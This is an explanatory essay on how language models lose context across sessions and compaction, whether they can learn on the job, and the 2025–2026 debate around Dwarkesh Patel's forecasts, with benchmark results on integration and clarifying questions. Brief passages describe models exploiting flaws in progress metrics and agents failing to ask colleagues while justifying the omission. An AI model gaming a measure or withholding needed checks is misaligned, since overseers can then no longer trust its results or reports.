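# Missing context and the lack of on-the-job learning as limits on the usefulness of AI

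## What a deployed language model retains and what it loses

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, do very well on tests of professional and scientific skill, but companies that give them real jobs often get less than the scores would suggest. One explanation is that a model starts work with no information about the organisation using it and, unlike an employee, does not get better at the job by doing it. Many people have advanced this explanation since 2025, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right around the Corner* (2025). Assessing it requires some knowledge of where such a system can store information and how long the information stays there.

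### Weights and the context window

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. To train the model, developers run it over enormous amounts of text, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers and successful work. The developer then saves the weights and puts the model on sale. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same until a new version comes out, no matter how many questions users ask or corrections they make.

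Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, says that whatever a model produces draws on its training or its current context. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. But Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, says that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

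Text in the context window can change a model's behaviour a good deal. A model shown three invoices coded the way one accounts department codes them will probably code the fourth to match. This is in-context learning, which means improvement that comes from material in the window, with no change to the model's weights. It lasts only as long as the material stays in the window.

Even within a single conversation, a deployed language model may not retain earlier messages on its own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding system Codex resends the conversation history with every new message. Each request is stateless, meaning that it relies on nothing left over from the previous one, so by the tenth message the model has to process the first nine again.

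Codex is an agent, a model that works in a loop. It requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and continues until it has an answer. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions, manages the context window and stores any notes. Much of what people call an AI system's memory is part of the harness, and the model can use it only when the harness puts it back into the window.

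Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that changing the weights as well requires training infrastructure and new performance and safety checks for every update, and risks catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new material). Many organisations cannot afford this, so their agents finish a deployment no more capable than when they started. All three researchers work for a company that makes a memory system for agents, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the problems they describe are real.

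### What becomes of one correction

Suppose a consultant asks a model for a client report, gets a page of bullet points, and replies, "Our clients dislike bullet points." The model writes the next draft in paragraphs. For the rest of the session, the harness sends the consultant's comment to the model along with everything else, and the model can keep applying it as long as it stays in the context window. Whether the model still has the comment in later sessions depends almost entirely on the software and the people who run it.

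Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared several of the possibilities in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*. They generated ten long conversations about software projects and wrote 1,146 questions about what the imaginary user had said or what had happened. Most questions concerned facts about the project, and the rest concerned the user's preferences about how the model should work or lessons from the model's own mistakes. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered the questions under different conditions.

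| What the model had to go on | Preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation in the window | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| A summary, after three rounds of compaction | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Nothing in the window, but training on the conversations | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Nothing at all | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |

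If the consultant closes the session and opens a new one, the bottom row applies. A transcript may still exist on a server, but it has no effect unless something loads it. Without it, the model can only guess, and it guesses preferences better than project facts, presumably because many people want the same ordinary things. That doesn't help here, because the model's default was bullet points and it will probably produce them again.

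A different risk in long sessions comes from compaction. When the conversation nears the limit of the window, the harness has the model summarise it, then replaces the conversation with the summary. This lets work continue more or less indefinitely, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. Dennis and colleagues shortened each conversation to about a sixth of its length, added a fresh conversation's worth of new work, and repeated the cycle. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first compaction, when it fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. Length alone can hardly explain the drop, because the summary and the new work together were not much longer than the original conversation. A larger model might make better use of a summary than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it would still lack any details the summary omitted.

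"Our clients dislike bullet points" is a preference, so these figures suggest it is more likely to survive than, say, the address of a database, though the odds vary a lot with the set-up. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that compaction lost 60% of facts. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a coding agent read ten invented operational facts once, from a file that then disappeared. Of the 108 summaries written without a separate store of notes, 106 contained none of the facts and two contained all ten, in both cases after the facts had resurfaced by accident. It seems that a summary can keep or drop a group of facts as a whole. If so, whether the consultant's remark survives may depend on what is next to it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* tells programmers to write their own summarising instructions when the default ones drop something that a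 later turn needs.

A safer course is to write the correction down. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starts every session with an empty context window, then loads two kinds of text file: instructions written by people, and notes the model writes for itself, including corrections. If the consultant states the preference on Tuesday and the model saves it, Claude Code loads that note on Thursday before the consultant types anything. Claude Code also rereads the main instruction file from disk after compaction, so those instructions are kept.

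In this case the model retains a sentence, which it still has to apply. Anthropic describes such files as context rather than enforced settings and does not promise strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or contradict one another. The model's own notes also stay on one machine, so a colleague may have to make the same correction again. The model can also apply a sentence where it doesn't belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule that an agent learns from one kind of programming error and that a shared memory then inserts into tasks of another kind. Similarly, a note about clients could lead the model to remove bullet points from an internal checklist where everyone wanted them.

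The last possibility is to train the correction into the weights. This does not normally happen with business customers, since OpenAI, for example, commits not to train on their data by default. Dennis and colleagues show that it can be done, at least on a small scale. They had a larger model extract facts from conversations and write about twenty short example dialogues for each fact, then trained a small set of additional weights on those dialogues. The model then answered questions about preferences slightly better with an empty context window than it had with the full conversation in the window. The researchers did not measure how the training affected the model's general abilities or its readiness to refuse harmful requests.

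At least one company already updates a commercial model from its use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights of its Composer model and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. But the signal is noisy and the method needs large batches, which Cursor gets by pooling billions of tokens from many users. The update therefore reflects what programmers in general seem to want. One consultancy's dislike of bullet points would be lost among the other data or offset by another firm's preference for them. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

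### What a new employee gains in six months

A junior consultant who heard the same remark would remember the rule and probably much of the context, such as which client had complained and how annoyed the partner sounded. The consultant might also suspect that clients who dislike bullet points will also dislike sentence fragments.

Chao, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994), in *Organizational Socialization: Its Content and Consequences*, surveyed 594 full-time professionals and found support for six areas of newcomer learning: proficiency at the work, and the organisation's politics, language, people, goals and values, and history. The last five are mostly what this reference means by organisational context, the things a worker needs to know about a particular employer.

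Some of what people learn on the job is easy to write down. *Application of Big Data Analysis on the Relationship between Career Delayed Gratification* describes a 1986 scheme by Fisher that separates explicit content, such as work standards and colleagues' names, from implicit content, such as a group's hidden rules of conduct. The implicit content overlaps with tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but have not put into words, or cannot. A file of notes can easily hold colleagues' names, but it is much less clear what anyone would write in it about hidden rules.

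Six months is a reasonable period to compare, at least for some jobs. The economist Andrew Weiss studied newly hired production workers and found large productivity gains in the first few months, but no noticeable improvement among those with more than six months in the job. Consultants and engineers may well keep improving for longer. *Socialization content and adjustment outcome* followed people in China through the first seven months of their careers and found that those who learned their tasks faster also improved their performance faster.

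After a period in a job, an employee has facts, contacts, habits, a sense of what the boss wants, and practised skill. A model with notes can match the employee's knowledge of facts and may well exceed it, since the notes are permanent and the organisation can copy them to every agent it runs. Contacts are harder to replace, because a file can hold a name and a telephone number but does not make the person at the other end inclined to help. The organisation can write a habit, such as running the tests before declaring the work finished, into the instructions, though the model then depends on reading them every time. The sense of what the boss wants is perhaps the hardest to replace, because an employee builds it from hundreds of small reactions that nobody would think to record.

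A new model has some advantage over a new employee in practised skill, since it can write competent code in its first minute, which few new employees can do. Economists distinguish a worker's total experience from tenure, the time spent in the present job. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* uses a survey of managers to separate the effects of the two on productivity. In these terms, a new model has an enormous amount of experience but no tenure, and without some store outside its weights, it will still have no tenure after six months.

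### Continual learning and on-the-job learning

Continual learning is the research term for a system that keeps learning from a sequence of experiences without losing what it learned before. For decades it referred to neural networks whose weights changed with each new task, and much of the work went into stopping new training from overwriting old. With language-model agents the term has widened. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses the wider sense in one formula:

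(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. In an ordinary deployment the weights don't change (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ), so any learning has to be stored in s. If the harness stores nothing either, the system is the same after a thousand tasks as it was before the first.

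In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on how to test for on-the-job learning, Parth Asawa (2026) adds that the system should learn from little experience, while operating, and stay stable over a long period. Asawa also points out that remembering a fact is not necessarily learning. A model may be able to repeat that clients dislike bullet points and still use them in its work.

On-the-job learning is narrower than continual learning, because it means lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing it and receiving feedback. A model that studied chemistry and then Portuguese, and retained both, would be a continual learner but would not have learned a particular job. If the developer trained the model on a thousand other firms' reports, that would not count either, however much the next report improved, because the feedback has to be the kind that work produces. Tablan and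 colleagues give examples: whether the customer accepted the solution, whether a colleague had to edit the draft before sending it, and whether the product passed its compliance checks. Some of these signals are only a yes or no, while others contain the right answer. The definition does not require a change to the model's weights, so notes that produce lasting improvement also count.

Most benchmarks cannot measure any of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and testers usually present and score each task separately. The score shows how well a model does from a fresh start, with whatever information the designers included.

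When a model with excellent scores disappoints an employer, the employer can't tell why from the scores. The cause may be an integration problem, which disappears once the organisation supplies the right information, access and tools. For example, the consultancy's reports might be fine once it gives the model its style guide. Or the cause may be a capability deficit, which remains even when the model has everything the job offers. In that case, the model has the style guide, past reports and the clients' comments on them in its context window, but it still misses things in its drafts that a colleague with six months on the job would catch. The central question here is which of the two explains the disappointing results, or how much each contributes.

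Tablan and colleagues describe a customer-service benchmark set in a bank, where agents have to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 policy documents. Leading models had published success rates of around 25%. The best models still reached only about 40% when given the essential documents in the prompt, so having to search for them accounts for only some of the failures.

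## The 2025 argument that AI must learn on the job to be useful

Dwarkesh Patel is probably the best-known advocate of the view that the fault lies in the models. He interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast and employs a few people to produce it, so he has also looked for work of his own to hand over to AI. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, disputed the claim that existing AI systems would change the economy more than the internet has, even if all progress stopped. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.)

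Large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models by mid-2025, and Patel doubted that stodgy management was the reason. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his own business to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, text-in, text-out tasks that ought to suit a language model perfectly.

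Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get slightly better with practice, and less because of raw intelligence. He says language models do not improve this way, and that neither prompts and summaries nor custom training for each task can give them the same benefit. If all of this is true, the transcripts are mediocre mostly because the models lack this ability, and an employer can't fix them by explaining things better.

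### Experience and ability

Patel cites his own editors as evidence for the value of experience. They became very good by noticing many small things, such as what the audience responds to and what kind of material excites Patel, and by thinking about how to improve their daily routine, without anyone having to design an exercise for each of these.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that models do not yet learn as people do but denies that they must do so to be useful. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz argues that companies would gradually build their work around what models do well, instead of giving up whenever a model doesn't fit a job designed for a person. An employer who thinks this way would work out which parts of editing require having worked with the host for a long time, and give the model the rest.

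By September 2026 Patel's team was doing something like this. A paid advertisement published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* describes an AI agent that works as a producer. When the human editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well this works, but it is plausible that the agent does the clerical matching while a person still does the editing. Mowshowitz's objection therefore counts against the idea that AI must learn on the job to be useful at all. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that AI must learn on the job to take over a whole position, since someone who knows the business still has to do the parts that need that knowledge.

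Mowshowitz also points out how much employers invest in people. Some employees bring in no net profit for years, and American doctors go through medical school and then a residency that loses money and needs a subsidy. Hardly anyone has put comparable effort into an AI system. Patel's hundred hours amount to two or three weeks of full-time work, and he presumably allows a new editor longer. But Patel's point is that most of the effort in those first weeks comes from the editor, who learns from the work and some comments from the employer.

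Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought something else was holding models back in most useful work. He pointed out that coding agents at the time could not match a human programmer who had three hours for a task, usually because they were bad at acting independently or got confused. He allowed that Patel's podcasting tasks could be an exception. This seems to me the strongest reply to the first premise, because developers have since made coding agents far better through ordinary training, without giving them a programmer's ability to learn at work. Many of the failures that were put down to missing experience in 2025 may therefore have come from a lack of ability.

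### Prompts, summaries and the saxophone lesson

Patel says that models can learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites each paragraph and shows the model the result. After about four paragraphs, the model starts making good suggestions. But when the session ends, it loses everything it learned about his style.

Patel argues that written instructions can't replace learning from practice, and he uses music teaching to explain why. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and when that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the next. Patel thinks no child would learn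 this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model. He repeated the comparison in August 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with an infinite line of students who each leave notes for the next. He concluded that at some point the experience has to accumulate in a brain.

Mowshowitz replies that the teacher of a language model has some unusual advantages. The instructions can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the student can use tools, and the teacher can send in exactly the same student, in the same state, as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz is also confident of being able to program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly, given enough work, though the programmer would then have done most of the learning.

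The comparison is strongest for tacit knowledge. Nobody can describe exactly what a wind player's lips and breath should do, and a beginner couldn't follow the description anyway. A language model that edits transcripts, unlike a beginner, can already write fluently and mostly lacks information about one person's preferences. Some of these are easy to write down, such as "cut the small talk at the start", but others probably aren't, such as when a digression is charming enough to keep. Patel's conclusion depends on hard-to-describe knowledge being a large part of most jobs, and he offers examples of it but no measurement.

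Patel's example of a failed summary comes from programming. He and Claude Code would work out an optimisation, he would tell the tool to compact the session, and it would often then undo the optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had run into the same problem and suggested doing what human programmers do, adding a comment to the code to explain why the odd-looking part should stay. He did not yet know whether this worked. It has a good chance, since the model will see the comment when it opens the file to edit it, but somebody has to realise beforehand which reasons are worth recording. Patel also expects summaries to do worse outside software, where less of the work consists of text.

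The essay-writing example supports Patel's argument less than he seems to think. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model his style, he could save them, add similar ones and load them all at the start of the next session, as Mowshowitz proposes. If that worked, the model's bad first drafts would be an integration problem. Patel mentions a lot of fiddling with system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), but he doesn't report trying saved examples.

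Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, when he asked the host, Dwarkesh Patel, whether he gave the model enough context and the tools to fetch the rest. In the same conversation, Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas left open whether a capable model with good written notes would be enough, or whether developers would have to update the weights for each user. Until then, developers had only tried the notes.

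### Training for jobs in advance

Developers can also improve a model at a task with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. For office work this requires an environment, a practice version of the task with a way to score it. Patel objected that his editors would never have become so good if he had needed to build an environment for every small part of their work. A smarter model might build its own, turning a general comment from Patel into a set of practice problems, but this sounded very hard to him and he was unsure how widely it would apply.

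Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described another weakness on the podcast in October 2025, in the episode *AGI is still a decade away*. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, reinforcement learning makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

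Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree. In Greenblatt's view, people at work mostly learn by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then changing what they do. An AI system could train on the same signals. It would do worse than a person because it judges its own work less reliably and needs more examples to learn the same thing, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt thought that simple additional training, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into a product that was easy to use.

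Douglas and Bricken made the most ambitious claim. They said that even if research stalled completely, existing methods could automate white-collar work within about five years if companies collected enough of the right data. Bricken thought this would pay even if developers had to train the model on each task separately, because the cost is trivial compared with the salaries. If they are right, the fourth premise is false, because a model would already be trained for a job before starting it and would not need to learn by doing it.

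Patel gave his best answer in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which Vasco Grilo (2026) later reposted in full. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because a lab would need a separate training programme for the way it prepares its slides and for each of its other small, lab-specific tasks, whereas a human assistant picks up each one from a few remarks.

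An environment that costs C to build and saves each of n workplaces s pays for itself when n × s is greater than C. For using a web browser, n is in the millions, and Douglas and Bricken are plainly right. For one lab's slides, n is 1, and the lab may change its method next year. The disagreement therefore depends on how working hours divide between tasks that many employers share and tasks specific to one. Patel says that every worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and Douglas points to the enormous total of white-collar salaries, but neither estimates the division. If AI makes environments much cheaper to build, they could also become worthwhile for rarer tasks.

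Douglas conceded that no mechanism existed for setting up a feedback loop for Patel's podcast, but suspected that with one, models would become incredibly good at whatever Patel wanted. Users' ordinary reactions are also hard to interpret. Douglas sometimes closes a coding suggestion that is 90% right and copies out the useful part, and software that counted this as a rejection would teach the model the wrong lesson.

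### The forecasts

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Models would take over many tasks but few whole jobs. For example, Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it because he couldn't get the model to improve over time or learn his preferences. The 25% figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and nobody can check it directly because progress did not stop.

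He also made two forecasts at even odds. The first was that by 2028 AI would handle the taxes of his small business from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This would include finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. The second was that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

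The tax forecast has little to do with learning on the job, since an AI could do Patel's taxes perfectly and still forget by the following spring which expenses he had queried. Patel chose 2028 because it is hard to teach models to use a computer. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can score the attempt, and there is no huge archive of recorded computer use to train on, as there is for text. Mowshowitz expected both abilities sooner, and noted that tax work consists of short, common steps that are easy to check.

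Patel was more optimistic about the longer term. He argued that once models can learn at work, copies of one model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, and that the model might then quickly become a superintelligence even without further research.

### Karpathy's agreement and Amodei's answer

Karpathy agreed that models lack continual learning. He said that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils part of it into its weights. Language models have no such phase. Karpathy suggested adding one, with a separate set of extra weights for each person. Dennis and colleagues later did something similar on a small scale.

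But Karpathy saw the inability to learn on the job as one of several deficits. Agents also lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input and were bad at using computers. Karpathy estimated, from intuition built over some 15 years in the field, that fixing all of this would take about a decade. One of Karpathy's examples shows a problem that better memory or more information might not fix. While writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot, Karpathy replaced a standard component for coordinating several processors with a custom one. The coding models kept trying to put the standard component back, because they relied too heavily on how programmers usually do such things and could not adapt to a project that did them differently. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, gave more weight to missing information, judging that outside coding,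 a lack of context and trouble with computer use were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence.

Patel put the video-editor test to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in February 2026, in the episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei thought an AI editor could do the job by reading all the previous interviews, the history of edits and what people said online about each episode, and by asking Patel and the staff questions. He thought it would first have to become more reliable at using a computer. Patel objected that even then, he would have no ongoing way to help it improve.

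Amodei then turned to programming, where people seldom complained that Claude Code was unfamiliar with their code or hadn't been at the company for a year. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei responded that Patel was conceding the main point, because if a model can read the codebase and then do the work, it has in its context window everything the human programmer spent six months learning.

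Both of them seem to be right. Reading can replace a good deal of experience when the work leaves a full written record, but otherwise the model has nothing to read. Video editing is somewhere in between. The finished episodes show what Patel approved, and the edit history shows some of what he rejected, but the reasons may have come up in a conversation that nobody recorded.

Amodei described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter version of human learning on the job, and noted that a person would need days or weeks to read the million tokens that fit in a context window. Patel pointed out that this is still much less than six months on the job. Amodei considered longer windows an engineering problem, thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and expected most of AI's economic effect to come without it. He guessed, at roughly even odds,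 that an AI editor as good as a human with six months' experience was one to three years away. Amodei sells the product he was assessing, but Anthropic also sees more of its business use than almost anyone.

Other researchers were just as divided. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view, while the researcher Nathan Lambert called continual learning a "nerd snipe", an irresistible distraction for clever people, and expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from it. Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development.

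### How much one podcast can show

Patel's experience counts against institutional resistance as the explanation for limited use of AI, at least in his own firm. In a large company, a promising AI tool can fail because a lawyer objects or a manager makes no effort to adopt it. Patel owns the business, likes the technology and had nobody to veto it, as he told Douglas, but he still hired people.

It is much weaker evidence of a capability deficit. Patel built the tools, did the scoring and wrote the essay, and he did not compare a model that had a full set of examples with one that had none. The tasks are also unusual. Matt Reardon, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, accused Patel of assuming that the work closest to him is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz more kindly says that Patel is exceptionally good at what he does, and that most white-collar hours go into work far less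 personal than making his podcast. A claims processor, for example, relies less on taste and perhaps has less need to spend six months working for the same boss.

Patel also gave models a higher rating in the conversation with Amodei. He guessed that they did a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, compared with five out of ten for his text tasks eight months earlier. These are rough impressions, but they fit Greenblatt's suspicion that part of the gap was ordinary ability. Patel still looked for people to hire, however. A sponsor's message published with *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* in August 2026 describes how an AI agent helped him search for a new human editor.

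Every, another small media company, has grown from four people to about 30 since the days of GPT-3 and was still hiring in 2026, even though its staff use coding agents all day. This suggests that Patel is not alone in finding that heavy use of AI leaves plenty for people to do. It doesn't show that Every's agents fail to learn, because a growing business needs more people for many reasons. Neither company's experience shows whether 25% is the right figure for white-collar employment as a whole.

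### The dilemma of December 2025

In his December essay, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for large numbers of environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He therefore could not see why some people expected AGI soon and were also enthusiastic about the training.

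The first half of this argument is too strong, because training models in advance is useful even if they will soon learn on the job. Hospitals expect doctors to learn on the job and still want them to have been to medical school. A developer that teaches a model Excel pays once, and then every customer has a model that knows Excel on the first day. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but answers that people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. He is probably right, but advance training can be useful without being sufficient. Developers also need something to sell in the meantime, and even if learning on the job were only two years away, two years of revenue from models that are better at spreadsheets could pay for the training environments.

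Amodei gave a more fundamental answer in February. He said Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to give models varied practice, not to teach every skill separately, just as it did not use ordinary text to show a model every possible sentence. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text and did poorly on anything else. Once developers used a broad sample of the internet, models began to do things nobody had specifically taught them, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out how the two were related. If practice at many jobs has the same effect, it is a way to produce a model that can learn new ones, and Patel's two options are not alternatives. Amodei said Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. Patel worried that no well-established public trend in reinforcement learning supported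 such hopes.

Patel also took the spending as a sign that the companies expected their models to remain poor at picking up skills on their own, since automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills. This is possible, but a company that simply wanted to sell software to consultants this year would also teach its models those skills.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that people will have to invent the missing learning ability, at roughly the usual pace of research. Some of Patel's opponents instead expected narrow training to produce an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies of it to then work out how to learn from experience. Patel objected that running more copies would not make up for what each one lacked. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's learning abilities could solve a problem that people had failed to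 solve for most of a century, though within a year he had largely come to accept his opponents' view.

### Superintelligence before a video editor

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, announced on 13 November that he had changed his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

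Progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Models did this without much ability to ask deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics, which is a serious limitation there because mathematicians mainly want understanding. Patel argues that it matters much less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know which change makes a model better and can find out by running experiments. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot in that work. He also cites Anthropic's report that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

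This is close to the shortcut that he dismissed in December 2025. He has changed his mind about whether AI must learn like a person before it can do the research that leads to such AI. He does not restate his 2032 forecast for the video editor, but it must have moved earlier as well. If AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, it will presumably be able to learn an editing job by then.

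Patel's view of what present models can do at work has hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who suspected him of never using AI in a real job. He said he had spent the past year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and general ability to follow from that.

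For this to work, automated researchers need a measure of progress towards the missing ability. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining such a measure is most of the problem, since models will exploit any flaw in it. Patel proposes several, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters a video game it has never played. The game does test learning from experience, but it provides a score, whereas an editor has to learn from a host who may take a week to watch the cut and then say only that the middle drags.

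Patel replies that improvements in AI tend to help with more than the tasks researchers developed them on. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods proved useful elsewhere too. Both examples are fair, but these same advances led to GPT-6, and Patel still needs a person to edit his podcast.

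## Missing information, failure to learn and poor integration compared

When Patel says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, he could be describing any of several problems that people call a lack of context. The model may never have received his opinion of a cut. It may have his comments on file but not read them, or it may read them and still make the same kind of cut again. Better filing would help with only some of these problems.

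Suppose an agent writes the monthly sales report for a wholesaler, and in March it subtracts a batch of returned kettles from the month's sales. The finance director objects that the returns shouldn't count, because the manufacturer recalled the kettles and is paying for them. The company can test at least six explanations for the error.

| Why the agent made the mistake | What to try | Kind of failure |
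|---|---|---|
| Nobody had recorded the deal with the manufacturer | Have the director write it down, then rerun the report | Integration problem, if the director can put it into words |
| The deal was in a folder the agent couldn't open | Open the folder to the agent and change nothing else | Integration problem |
| The agent could have opened the folder or asked, but did neither | Compare a run where it has to ask with a run where it has the answer | Capability deficit, unless a simple instruction to ask cures it |
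| The agent had read about the deal and subtracted the kettles anyway | Supply only the deal and the sales figures | Capability deficit, if the mistake remains |
| The director had corrected the same mistake in February | Paste the February correction into the March session | Integration problem, if the mistake disappears |
| The agent kept the correction about kettles, but in April it subtracts recalled toasters | Try new cases that the correction should and shouldn't cover | Capability deficit |

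### Information out of reach

An agent may be unable to tell whether a deal was never written down or is in a folder it can't open, but the locked folder is much easier to fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sometimes offers generic advice because a limit on its requests keeps it from reading the order history. A customer would probably mistake this for a lack of intelligence.

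Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, kept eighteen customer-service tasks the same and changed who held the information and the tools. Four OpenAI models succeeded 83% of the time on average when they had the tools themselves. The success rate fell to 74% when they had to send every request through one intermediary, and to 45% when six simulated specialists each held a part and the agent had to find out who did what.

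That looks like a 38-point integration problem. But going from one intermediary to six specialists lowered GPT-5.2's score by 63 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 11, a drop small enough to be chance with so few tasks. The imaginary organisation was the same for both, so much of GPT-5.2's difficulty came from the model itself. A company could remove the failure by giving the agent direct access, and a developer could remove much of it by building a model that is better at getting information from people. The set-up was also harsher than most offices, since the specialists never told the agent whom to ask instead.

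### Not asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested more directly how well models ask for missing information. They took programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. They ran every task with the details restored, with a tool for asking a simulated human, and with neither. On the database tasks, four models from early 2026 succeeded 86% to 91% of the time when they had all the details, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask. One unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resolved 61% of the gaps but completed 39% of the tasks. Asking is also a smaller part of most jobs than it was in this test.

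Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where simulated users leave some of their requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of the information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 53% were about something the user had already stated and only 24% were about something the user had left out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that had a full directory of other agents and often contacted none of them. One justified this by "treating the available records as the drafting basis".

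The agent could have gotten the answer by asking, so its failure to ask is a capability deficit, though not necessarily a permanent one. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. A company should also try telling the agent to check with the director before leaving anything out. If that one instruction fixes the report, the problem was poor integration rather than a lack of capability.

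### Misusing what is in the window

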